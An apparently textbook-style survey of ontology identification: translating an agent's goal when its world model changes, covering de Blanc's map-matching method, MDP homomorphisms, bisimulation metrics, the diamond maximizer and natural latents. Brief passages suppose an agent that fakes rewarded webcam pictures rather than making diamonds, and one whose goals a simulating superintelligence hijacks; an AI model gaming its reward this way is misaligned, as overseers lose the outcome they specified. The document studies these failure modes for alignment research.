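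| Domain | GPT-5.2, no repairs | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Heavy | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ferry | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Gripper | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Miconic | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The check on the real goal never found an error, because every faulty proposal the program caught had already failed an earlier check. Cui and colleagues keep the check because their definition of soundness requires it. Passing all four checks shows only that the abstraction worked on the samples.

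The two domains that no model solved showed limits of both the method and the models. In Spanner, GPT-5.2 kept proposing "walk to a spanner" as a single action, but this can take several real steps and the method allowed only one step per action. GPT-5.2 also often assumed that the agent could walk back along a one-way corridor. In Forest, a hiker has to reach a point on a grid, and the key variable is the distance between two points. The logic required for the models' definitions cannot express that distance, so no number of repairs could have produced it.

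## Constructing a translation by matching two models

An agent that learns a new model from data may have no formula linking the new variables to the old ones. It can still compare how the two models respond to the same actions and the observations they predict. De Blanc builds a translation map τ from this comparison. He imagines a programmer who writes a goal for one model that people understand. Before anyone switches the agent on, a program translates that goal to every other model the agent might adopt.

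### A map in each direction

De Blanc's models have a finite number of states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on the current state. Both the transition and the observation can be random. The two models must use the same actions and observations, which de Blanc treats as fixed features of the agent's body.

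A model with n states consists of an n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and one output matrix A. Each column of Tˣ gives the probability of each next state from one current state, and each column of A gives the probability of each observation in one state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The map τ is also a matrix, and each of its columns gives the probabilities that one new state corresponds to each of the old states.

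De Blanc sets three requirements:

1. τ depends only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states make no difference.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the states of one produces the other, τ is such a relabelling.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, τ is nearly a relabelling.

The second requirement covers only a trivial change of model. The third matters in practice, and de Blanc defends it by arguing that two models of the same reality should both resemble that reality and therefore each other.

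A relabelling can be reversed, so de Blanc also looks for a map from old states to new ones, written here as β. He writes it as the inverse of τ, although it need not be one. Together the maps should let each model simulate the other, as in a bisimulation. To predict what action x does in a new state, the agent translates the state with τ, applies x in the old model and translates the result back with β. This prediction is βT₀ˣτ in matrix form, read from right to left, and it should be close to T₁ˣ. In the other direction, τT₁ˣβ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models should also agree on observations, so A₀τ should be close to A₁, and A₁β close to A₀.

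De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

It is 0 when the two agree. If p makes an outcome certain and q gives it probability one half, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If q gives probability 0 to something that p allows, the divergence is infinite. De Blanc takes each model's own columns as the true distributions and the predictions made through the maps as the approximations. For two matrices, D adds up the divergences of the columns, and the best maps minimize

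Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ βT₀ˣτ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀τ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ τT₁ˣβ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁β).

The paper's formula has βA₀τ and τA₁β in the two output terms. Those products are not defined in general, because β takes one entry for each old state and A₀ produces one for each observation. The version above follows the paper's prose instead.

### Four squares become five

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

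De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by hill climbing, which repeatedly makes small changes that lower the score. The best τ from ten runs is shown below, with squares numbered from the left.

| Old square | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

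To translate a goal, the agent adds up the rows of the old goal squares. "Stand at the right end" means old square 4, whose row is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so the goal carries over exactly to new square 5. De Blanc notes that this is the intuitive answer.

This case is easy because the agent can see the right end. Any weight linking new square 5 to another old square would make the old model predict the wrong observation there. A goal defined on perceptions, such as "see the right end", would have kept its meaning after the change without a map.

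"Stand second from the right" is harder, because the agent cannot see whether it has succeeded. This goal is old square 3, and its row gives the new squares membership 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The goal region therefore loses its sharp edge, since the third new square is only about half inside it.

The half membership arises because old square 3 was both second from the right and third from the left. In the longer corridor those are two different squares, 4 and 3, and the old goal does not determine which description mattered. Goals that treat old squares 2 and 3 alike avoid this problem. For example, "Stand at neither end" gives the three middle squares membership 1, 0.999 and 1, where the missing 0.001 is due to rounding. Of the 16 possible goal regions in the old corridor, 8 treat old squares 2 and 3 alike.

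An agent that needs a definite region has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, "second from the right" becomes new square 4 alone, while "second from the left" becomes new squares 2 and 3. The two goals are mirror images, so nothing in the corridor justifies this difference. It arises because the search happened to give the middle square a membership of 0.496 in one goal and 0.503 in the other. A threshold of 0.9 treats both goals alike and keeps only the square with full membership. A threshold of 0.4 also treats them alike but includes the middle square in both.

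### Going there and back

The published β sends the old ends to the new ends. It sends old square 2 to new square 2 with probability 0.715, new square 3 with 0.270 and new square 1 with 0.014. It sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715, new square 3 with 0.283 and new square 1 with 0.001.

De Blanc multiplies the two maps and finds that both products are close to an identity matrix, so an agent could translate a state into the other model and back and nearly recover the original. Recomputing the products supports this for translations that start in the old model, where the four squares return to themselves with probabilities 1, 0.851, 0.855 and 1. The paper lists a probability of 0.137 that old square 3 returns as old square 1, but this appears to be a misprint, because the published maps give 0.001 and the printed column adds up to 1.136 instead of 1.

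For a trip that starts in the new model, the return probabilities are 1, 0.715, 0.276, 0.715 and 1. The middle square is more likely to come back as square 2 (0.360) or square 4 (0.355) than as itself, so "nearly recover" overstates the result for that square. Some loss is unavoidable because each of the four old squares can contribute at most 1 to the sum of the five return probabilities, so the sum cannot exceed 4 for any pair of maps. For the published maps, the sum is about 3.7.

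### The choice of divergence and the search

One commenter in an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, asks why the method uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a choice the paper doesn't explain. The commenter also worries that the divergence is not symmetric, since D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) usually differ. The total score is still symmetric in the old and new models because it contains matching terms for both directions.

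The order of p and q inside each term matters, and a short calculation supports de Blanc's order. Moving left can end in any of four squares in the new corridor, but only three in the old one. No pair of maps can reproduce the new transitions exactly, so every pair puts some probability on a wrong square. If p and q were exchanged, any such mistake would make its term infinite. Every pair of maps would then have an infinite total, so minimizing the total could not identify a best pair.

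The objection still matters because the divergence affects what kind of map the search can find. If neither map contains fractions, every prediction is a single square, and the divergence is zero if that square is right and infinite if it is wrong. At least one prediction must be wrong in this corridor, so the score rules out every such pair of maps. If the score instead added up the probability placed on wrong outcomes, the published maps would score about 4.6, and a simpler pair would do better. In that pair, τ sends new square 3 to old square 2, β sends old square 2 to new square 2, and the other squares are matched in the obvious way. It gets four of the 18 possible moves wrong, for a score of 4.

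Removing the fractions doesn't remove the ambiguity. The mirror image of the simpler pair sends new square 3 to old square 3 and also scores 4. The simpler pair translates "second from the right" as new square 4, while its mirror image translates it as new squares 3 and 4. An agent that kept only one pair would have a sharp goal region but no sign that the other was equally good, whereas the 0.496 in de Blanc's map at least indicates the ambiguity.

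The search is unreliable. De Blanc reports that his program found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, although better maps exist. Even the best published pair, which comes to about 6.88 under the score given above with natural logarithms, can be improved by hand. Splitting new square 3 evenly, and sending each middle old square to its nearest match with probability 0.71 and to new square 3 with probability 0.29, lowers the score to about 6.79. This hardly changes the translated goals, but in a larger model the agent would have no hand calculation to check its result against.

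Gromov-Wasserstein matching, a related method, has the same difficulty. It pairs up the points of two spaces so that distances between points in one resemble distances in the other. *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality* (Rioux, Marks and colleagues, 2026) notes that this problem is generally non-convex, so a search can get stuck short of the best match. The paper proposes algorithms with convergence guarantees for a version that adds a penalty to smooth the problem.

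De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not tractable for large models. The two maps have 40 entries in the short corridor. They would have 1,600 for the report's 20-state corridor and its 40-state refinement, and they could not be written out at all for a model too rich to list its states. He also leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the models use time steps of different lengths, and when the models are continuous. Time steps can differ even in a simple refinement. If the agent moves one half-cell at a time in the new model, two new steps match one old step, but the score compares each new step with one old step.

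### Two rooms that look alike

Improving the score or the search can't help if the old model contains two states with the same structure. Suppose it has an east room and a west room that look the same. The agent can stay or cross to the other room, and its goal is to be in the east room. A better model also has two rooms, numbered 1 and 2, that behave in the same way. The structure of the two models doesn't determine whether room 1 or room 2 is the east room.

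The following derivation is not in de Blanc's paper, but it follows directly from his score. Let S be the matrix that swaps the two old rooms. Crossing, staying and looking all work the same after the swap, so

S⁻¹T₀ˣS = T₀ˣ for each action x, and A₀S = A₀.

Take any pair of maps τ and β, and replace them with Sτ and βS⁻¹. The predictions for the new model do not change, because

(βS⁻¹)T₀ˣ(Sτ) = βT₀ˣτ and A₀(Sτ) = A₀τ.

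Swapping the two rooms leaves the old model unchanged. The predictions for the old model change only by that swap, so their divergences from it do not change either. Both pairs therefore have the same score, but if the first sends room 1 to the east room, the second sends it to the west room. An agent that picks a pair at random has an even chance of pursuing the wrong goal. If it averages the two pairs, each room gets membership one half, so any threshold accepts both or neither.

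The argument applies to any method that ignores labels, whatever measure of closeness it uses. It also shows that de Blanc's first two requirements conflict when a model has a symmetry, such as two identical rooms that can be swapped. If structure alone determines τ, swapping the rooms cannot change it, so Sτ = τ, but the swap changes any τ that is a relabelling.

*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for machine-learning models that represent the same data in different coordinates. A program must match the two sets of coordinates without any known pairs, using only the distances between points and how common each region is. The correct match is the only one that preserves both if and only if the data have no symmetry, because each symmetry produces another match that is just as good. *Cross-Domain Imitation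 Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021) has the same limitation for behaviour. It uses Gromov-Wasserstein matching to compare policies in different decision processes, and it recovers an optimal policy only up to a relabelling that preserves distances.

Syrota and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, an arbitrarily small change to the data's distribution can remove every symmetry, and that once there are none, a small enough change cannot create one. This makes symmetry less of a worry for natural data, but people often build identical rooms, and a programmer who writes a model by hand may well give two rooms the same numbers.

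A tiny difference may not help much either. Suppose the lights flicker on 1% of steps in one room and on 2% in the other. The correct match scores 0 and the swapped match only about 0.014. If the agent has overestimated one rate and underestimated the other, the swapped match can score better than the correct one.

A label that the two models share resolves the tie. If the agent knows that it was in the west room when it changed models, and that the new model places it in room 1, then room 2 must be the east room. Actions can also distinguish the rooms. For example, "go east" would move the agent if it were in the west room but leave it in place if it were in the east room. De Blanc's score uses the actions but not the agent's knowledge of where it is.

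### When the evidence supplies the map

An agent may not need to search for a map, because the evidence that leads it to a new model usually relates the new states to the old ones. Special relativity, for instance, limits relative speeds to the speed of light and also gives a rule for combining them, with results close to the old ones at low speeds. A physicist who accepts the theory does not have to match new speeds to old ones by comparing tables of predictions.

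This is a good reason to look for a supplied map first. That advice helps less when a learning program replaces one model with another without an explanation of either. De Blanc notes that people may not understand a model that an agent has learned from experience. They are also least able to write the map by hand in that case. Another commenter thinks any specific algorithm is premature, because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. The two-room case partly supports this objection, since no algorithm can recover information that the models do not contain.

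When somebody supplies a map, an agent can still use the score to check it by calculating the score for that map and a few alternatives, without running a search. If a programmer numbered the new squares from the wrong end, the score would reveal the mistake, because the map would predict the left wall where the agent sees the right one. The score would not reveal that somebody had swapped two identical rooms.

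### Homomorphisms between decision processes

The theory of homomorphisms offers an exact alternative. A homomorphism maps one MDP onto another while preserving its rewards and transition probabilities. In Ravindran's definition it has two parts. A function f sends each state to a state of the second model, and for each state s, a function gₛ translates the actions available there. For all states s and s′ and every action a available in s,

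T′(f(s′) | f(s), gₛ(a)) = Σ T(s″ | s, a) and R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a),

where the sum runs over every state s″ with f(s″) = f(s′).

Because gₛ can differ from state to state, a homomorphism can match left in one state with right in another, as in a corridor with a goal at each end. Ravindran proves that an optimal policy for the second model gives an optimal policy for the first. The agent translates its state with f, looks up the best action for the translated state, and takes any action that gₛ maps to it.

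The search for the smallest model of this kind has no local optima. Ravindran's algorithm groups state-action pairs by reward, then splits any group whose members have different chances of reaching some block of states. It always arrives at the same coarsest grouping. It runs in time polynomial in the number of pairs if it can quickly check which pairs are in a group. When a few variables describe a huge number of states, that check alone can be NP-hard.

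Replacing an agent's state variables often leaves two models, neither of which maps onto the other. Ravindran proves that two MDPs with the same actions have a bisimulation between them exactly when some third MDP is a homomorphic image of both, with the actions unchanged. The agent can therefore reduce each model as far as possible and check whether the results match. If they do, it can translate any goal made up of whole groups of merged states.

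In de Blanc's corridor, no map f from the new squares to the old ones can exactly preserve what the agent sees. New square 2 is one step from the left end, so it must map to old square 2, and new square 4 is one step from the right end, so it must map to old square 3. New square 3 is two steps from both ends, and the old corridor has no such square. Translating the actions doesn't help, since no action keeps the agent in a middle square. The two models also have no common image, because any merging would join squares that the agent can tell apart by walking to a wall.

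Ravindran also defines approximate homomorphisms, which average the rewards and transitions of the pairs they merge. If π is the policy carried back from the smaller model, its loss in value is at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) · (Kᵣ + (γ / (1 − γ)) · δ · Kₚ / 2),

where Kᵣ is the largest error in a reward, Kₚ is the largest total error in the transition probabilities of a state and action, and δ is the range of rewards in the smaller model. Suppose each action taken at the right end of the five-square corridor earns 1, all others earn nothing, and γ is 0.9. Merging squares 2 and 3 gives Kᵣ = 0, δ = 1 and Kₚ = 1, so the bound is 90, although no policy can earn more than 10. The actual loss is 0, because the smaller model still recommends moving right everywhere.

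A more basic obstacle is that homomorphisms compare rewards, so both models need a reward function. After a change of model, the agent has no reward function for the new states, and the translation is meant to construct one. De Blanc avoids this circularity by comparing observations instead.

### Distances between states of different models

A bisimulation metric is not itself a map between decision processes, as *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) points out, but an agent can turn its distances into one by sending each new state to the nearest old one. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* defines the distance between a state s of one MDP and a state s′ of another by

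d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ · W(s, s′, a) }.

Here W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn the first model's distribution of next states into the second's. This defines d in terms of itself, but a program can compute it by starting with all distances at 0 and applying the formula repeatedly. The distances always converge, so the calculation avoids the local optima of hill climbing. It has to compute a distance between every old state and every new one.

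This metric also compares rewards. To try it on de Blanc's corridor, we replace the reward difference with 0 if two squares look the same and 1 if they look different. With γ = 0.9, the distances from each new square are as follows.

| New square | Nearest old square | Distance | Next nearest | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.84 | 2 | 5.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.26 | 3 | 5.16 |
| 3 | 2 and 3, tied | 4.74 | 1 and 4, tied | 5.74 |
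| 4 | 3 | 4.26 | 2 | 5.16 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.84 | 3 | 5.65 |

The nearest-square map agrees with de Blanc's wherever his is certain, but it gives an exact tie for the middle square, where his gives 0.503 against 0.496. "Stand at the right end" again translates to new square 5. For "stand second from the right", the agent can see from the tie that the models don't determine whether square 3 counts. All the distances are large because the metric assumes the worst sequence of actions, and some sequence eventually reveals that the corridors have different lengths.

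Under the original metric, if the agent uses the nearest-state map to carry an optimal policy from the old model to the new one, its loss in the new model is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between a new state and its nearest old state. This bound concerns reward, so it does not cover the version of the metric that compares observations.

The metric also has a "lax" version, which can match different actions, as lax bisimulation does. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) reports that lax bisimulation is the same relation as an MDP homomorphism. An agent whose motors have changed could use the lax metric, which addresses one of the cases de Blanc left open.

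But letting actions match freely can remove a label that the agent needs. Suppose the two ends of the corridor look alike. With fixed actions, the agent can identify the right end as the place where moving right has no effect. If "left" in one model may match "right" in the other, the corridor and its mirror image become indistinguishable, and "stand at the right end" could mean either end.

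## The diamond maximizer and goals stated in an outdated world model

De Blanc's method compares two existing models, but the builders of a long-lived agent have only the old one, and they must state the agent's goal before anyone knows what will replace that model. The standard example is the diamond maximizer, a problem that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed on his website Arbital.

In Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, the task is to write a program that, if run on an impossibly large but finite computer, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The value of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. We can get a goal region from this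 by counting a state as a success if it contains at least a tonne of diamond.

Yudkowsky chose diamond because its definition is exact. Human values are hard to write down, and an agent that pursues a rough description of them may find an extreme outcome that fits the description but nobody wants. With diamond, an outcome that scores well should just contain a lot of diamond. The problem also assumes unlimited computing power, so the program can't fail by being too slow. If nobody can write the program even then, the complexity of human values cannot be the whole reason it is hard to give an agent the right goal.

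Some of the remaining difficulties have little to do with state variables. The computer is a physical object, so the agent must understand that it can damage its own hardware, and it may meet other agents that can predict its choices. Yudkowsky removes these difficulties in an "unreflective" version of the problem, where the computer is outside the physics of the world and no other agent models it. He thinks the main difficulty left is ontology identification, which means linking a goal to the agent's model when the designers don't know what that model will look like.

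### What the programmers may not know

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two gaps in the programmers' knowledge. First, they may not know what the world is made of. They could define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may be made of something unknown. Second, even if their physics is correct, they may not know where the agent's model represents diamond.

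The second gap is easiest to see in AIXI-tl, a finite version of AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t and predict the agent's observations and rewards. The programmers know what a program's output means because it has to match the data from the agent's webcam, but they don't know what the rest of the program represents. The program might model the room atom by atom in a format that nobody can read. Or it might predict well by simulating a universe whose inhabitants have worked out what the webcam will show, in which case the nearest thing to a diamond count would be a thought in one of their heads. No general rule extracts the amount of diamond from every such program.

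Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds removes the need to look inside the program, but the agent can then build a device that shows the webcam such pictures, just as it could warm the thermometer instead of the room.

The two gaps can occur separately. If an agent has a perfect model of physics that its programmers can't read, only the second gap is present. The agent in Yudkowsky's main example has only the first, because its programmers can read every part of its model.

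### An agent that believes only in atoms

Suppose the programmers know the atomic theory of 1900 but no nuclear physics. Their agent's model stores each atom as a type number and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6, so each carbon atom in diamond is a type 6 atom bonded to exactly four others of type 6, and a short program can count the atoms that fit this description.

Yudkowsky calls the agent AIXI-atomic and makes two allowances for it. Classical physics gets some ordinary facts wrong, such as the light that hot objects give off, so he lets the programmers patch its laws until they reproduce everything observed so far. A universe of atoms also doesn't indicate where the agent is. He therefore gives the agent a fixed rule for turning simulated light at the webcam into webcam data. The agent then works as follows:

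1. It considers only universes made of classical atoms, so the counting program runs on any future it considers.
2. It gives each of these universes a prior probability.
3. It uses the fixed rule to work out which observations each universe predicts.
4. It updates the probabilities on what it actually observes.
5. For each possible action, it averages the resulting amount of diamond over all the universes, weighted by their probabilities.
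6. To look further ahead, it assumes that it will go on updating and maximizing diamond until some fixed time.
7. It takes the action with the highest average.

As long as an ordinary atomic universe fits the evidence, this agent should make diamonds and pass any test the programmers run. Problems start when it sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. A person would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and keep counting those, but the agent has no hypothesis in which nuclei exist. According to Arbital, the simplest atomic universe that fits the new evidence contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

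The agent's rules for belief lead it to that hypothesis, absurd as it looks. Suppose the agent halves a universe's prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, and the giant computer takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the ordinary atomic universe. Suppose also that the giant-computer hypothesis predicts each experimental reading with certainty, while the atomic hypothesis gives each reading a probability of one half. After 1,000 readings, the two hypotheses are equally probable. After 1,020, the giant computer is about a million times as probable.

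The agent now tries to maximize diamond in the universe that contains the giant computer. Under this hypothesis, a diamond on the programmers' desk is a pattern in the computer's memory, so it doesn't count. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious how the agent would behave. It might look for actions whose simulated effects somehow influence the atoms outside the computer, but it has no reason to turn the carbon around it into diamond.

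### Why disbelief and indifference look the same

We can describe this agent as holding a false belief, that carbon atoms are fundamental. We can equally describe it as not caring about any other kind of carbon. To see why the two descriptions predict the same behaviour, let A stand for the universes with fundamental carbon atoms and N for all the others, and suppose that an agent assigns the same utility c to everything that happens in N. The expected utility of an action a is then

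P(A) · E[D | a, A] + P(N) · c,

where D is the amount of diamond made of fundamental carbon. The agent's actions cannot change which kind of universe it lives in, so the second term is the same for every action. The factor P(A) is also the same for every action. The agent therefore ranks actions by E[D | a, A], which is what an agent with P(N) = 0 does.

Suppose P(A) is one in a million. The agent can either press graphite, which makes 1,000 tonnes of diamond in N and none in A, or signal whoever runs the giant computer, which yields one tonne in A and none in N. With c = 0, each agent counts the following expected amounts.

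| Agent | Press graphite | Send signal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives N zero probability | 0 | 1 | signal |
| Believes in N but is indifferent to it | 0 | 0.000001 | signal |
| Believes in N and counts six-proton nuclei | 999.999 | 0.000001 | press |

The first two agents differ in every non-zero value by a factor of a million, which never changes a choice. Their choices would differ only if the second agent gave A zero probability, because every action would then tie.

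So letting the agent consider nuclear universes does not fix the fault. If its utility function stays constant across them, it moves from the first row of the table to the second and still sends the signal. Somebody has to extend the agent's goal as well as its beliefs. Watching its predictions would not reveal the fault either, because the giant computer predicts nuclear experiments correctly.

Yudkowsky compares the indifferent agent to a person who learns that everything is made of atoms and concludes that love and free will have no place in the world. The things the person valued still exist, but the person's desires respond to a mental picture of people, not of atoms.

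### An empty goal region

The old goal G is a set of states in the atomic model. Every state of the true model is an arrangement of nuclei, electrons and fields, and none contains a fundamental carbon atom. If we apply the old test literally, no new state maps into G, so the pullback of G is empty.

The giant computer gives the agent a kind of map that sends each true state to an atomic state where a computer stores an encoding of the true state. But whether that atomic state lies in G depends on the atoms outside the encoding, so a tonne of real diamond brings the agent no closer to its goal.

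An empty pullback is sometimes the right answer, as it was when the corridor turned out to end after cell 6. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* calls such a goal warrantless and gives the example of an agent looking for the sister of someone who has none. The diamond case is different because the intended objects exist. If a map sends each six-proton nucleus, with its electrons, to a carbon atom in the old model, the goal's pullback contains the states people would call diamond.

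An agent needs some way to tell these cases apart. One sign is whether the old term helped to predict observations. "Carbon atom" did, so something in the new model must account for its success, whereas no observation ever depended on the sister. This sign is not conclusive, because a term can help to explain many observations even if it refers to nothing real, as "phlogiston" did when chemists used it to name a substance they thought was released in burning.

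Yudkowsky calls the missing step utility rebinding, which means redefining the terms of a utility function so that they refer to the right things in the new model. He writes that no candidate formula for it exists. De Blanc's structural matching is arguably a candidate, but only for models with few enough states to list. It also assumes that the agent has adopted the new model, which AIXI-atomic cannot do.

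### Models with several levels

No practical agent would represent the world atom by atom. In Arbital's example of an aeroplane, an agent would think about wings when it works on aerodynamics and about atoms when it works on chemistry, while knowing in principle that the wings consist of atoms. With such a multi-level model, a goal that refers to atoms can lose its meaning whenever the agent works at another level.

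Suppose a diamond maximizer is planning a factory and, to save time, represents each slab of diamond as one object with a mass and a shape. The program that counts 6s bonded to four other 6s finds none, so the plan scores zero, even though the agent's model of physics hasn't changed. A coarser category can also mix goal and non-goal states. The category "hard, clear crystals" includes cubic zirconia, which contains no carbon, so the amount of diamond fails the expressibility test.

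This is why Yudkowsky expects the problem to appear long before an agent discovers new physics. An agent trying to think faster will keep looking for computational discoveries, such as a more efficient way to represent diamond, and these are much more common than discoveries that replace the laws of physics.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, also think that a deep mismatch over physics is a useful picture but not very likely. They are much more worried about messy mismatches, where the AI's internal variables are not recognisable as higher- or lower-level versions of human concepts. In a tidier example, an AI predicts society from principles about how ideas spread and never refers to what individual people believe. Those beliefs may still follow from its model, but no single variable contains them.

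The abstraction methods covered earlier assume that both levels, and the map between them, are complete. But an agent with a multi-level model fills in the lower level only where it needs to and is uncertain about much of it. The Arbital article reports that nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such models, even assuming infinite computing power. It suggests starting with two levels and a very simple system, such as a half adder, which is a circuit that adds two binary digits. The upper level would describe the sum, and the lower level would describe the logic gates.

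The article also says that programmers may avoid the problem in practice. They can update the goal themselves if they can read each change to the model quickly enough, or if most changes leave certain levels of the model intact. This requires a model they can read and an agent that waits for them.

### Readable hypotheses, descriptions and labelled causes

One proposed remedy is to restrict the agent's hypotheses to a language whose structure people can read. The Arbital article gives dynamic Bayesian networks as an unrealistic but simple example. These link variables at successive times, so a goal can refer to "the cause of this picture", a phrase with no clear meaning inside an arbitrary program. A richer language might describe objects, their causes and their categories. The hope is that the simplest hypothesis that predicts the evidence would already contain diamond as a category, and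 a program could then look it up.

AIXI-atomic shows how this can fail even when hypotheses are written in readable terms. Its language was too poor to describe the world directly, so its best hypothesis used readable atoms to build an unreadable computer. A more expressive language makes this less likely but not impossible, since a Bayesian network can also simulate another program. If describing the world directly takes more bits than describing a simulator and the program it runs, an agent that prefers simpler hypotheses will select the simulator. The remedy therefore depends on how well the language suits the world, which the programmers cannot fully check in advance.

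Even in a readable model, a program still has to find the diamond. A second proposal is for the program to search for whatever fits a description. For carbon, it could look for things that each contain six small parts of one kind, six of another and six of a third, and that are each joined to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern. The parts are electrons, protons and neutrons, but the program doesn't need names for them. It can repeat the search after each change of model, as long as the description still picks out the same thing.

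What counts as diamond depends on the description used. "Things bonded to four similar things", which requires no knowledge of nuclei, also fits silicon, because silicon crystals have the same tetrahedral pattern. Adding particle counts excludes silicon, but requiring six neutrons also excludes carbon-14, whose status the old atomic goal left unspecified. A description of small parts matches nothing when the agent represents a whole slab as one object. This approach works best when the new model adds detail and keeps the old relations, as nuclear physics did with chemical bonds.

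The third proposal defines diamond by examples. The programmers label some pictures as showing diamonds, and the agent looks in its model for what caused them. This requires no description of carbon, so the programmers' ignorance of physics does less harm. But every picture has many causes, including the light, the camera and the person who chose the label. Varying the lights and cameras rules out some of these without separating "a diamond was there" from "a person judged that a diamond was there", because both are true of every correctly labelled picture. If somebody labels cubic zirconia as diamond by mistake, the person's judgment fits the labels better than the presence of a diamond does.

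The Arbital article also describes a failure that it names after Paul Christiano. An agent able to reason about distant superintelligences might conclude that one of them is probably simulating it. The most probable cause of the agent's pictures would then be whatever the simulator had chosen, and the simulator could make that choice to control what the agent pursues.

The article proposes first testing these ideas in a small world that an agent can learn as a dynamic Bayesian network. The goal would concern the cause of the cause of the agent's observations, which a program would have to find in the learned model. Later versions would add evidence that changes the model and check whether the agent smoothly updates what it pursues. The article suggests passing unresolved ambiguities to the programmers, but the agent would still have to recognise when a case is ambiguous.

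### Natural latents

All these remedies assume that the new model contains something that corresponds to the old concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee this. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models agree on the probabilities of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the observables with latent variables, which the agent infers but does not observe. Alice wants to guarantee that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

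Alice's latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each observable alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose two cameras watch the door in the corridor, and each records whether it is shut, plus its own random noise. Either recording shows the state of the door, so redundancy holds. Once we know that state, only unrelated noise is left, so mediation holds too. Wentworth and Lorell's example from physics is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate it from either of two separate chunks of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the detailed state of the other.

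By their first theorem, any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. To see why in the exact case, suppose Bob's latent makes the two recordings independent. Once we fix its value, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent because they depend on different recordings, but they are also always equal because both give the state of the door. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Bob's latent determines the state of the door.

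The second theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Each satisfies mediation trivially, so the guarantee requires Alice's latent to be a function of each, which is redundancy.

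Redundancy is enough to carry a goal over. Suppose each recording also shows a shared light that is sometimes off. The door's state alone no longer explains everything the recordings have in common, so it isn't a natural latent. But each recording still shows whether the door is shut, so any latent that does explain everything they have in common determines the door's state.

The two identical rooms of the previous section fail this condition, as they should, so the theorem promises no translation for them.

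Real observations determine a latent only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the remaining uncertainty as the latent's entropy after we see one observable. For scale, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. In their worked example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and somebody flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and records the median of each. The two medians almost always agree unless the coin is nearly fair, and the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

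Given the bias, the two batches are exactly independent, so the bias satisfies mediation with no error. The approximate theorem adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error, which gives 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. An agent that knows the bias therefore has at most that much uncertainty about the median on average. The median is not a natural latent, because it shows only which side of one half the bias probably lies on.

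The bound can also be too weak to use. If each camera takes one reading of the door and is wrong 10% of the time, that reading leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the theorem's bound is about 0.94 bits out of a possible 1. If each camera takes nine readings with independent errors, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand times. The uncertainty then falls to at most about 0.01 bits, and the bound to about 0.02. This is the advantage of grouping observations into two large batches, which Wentworth and Lorell recommend because their bound gets worse as the number of separate observables grows.

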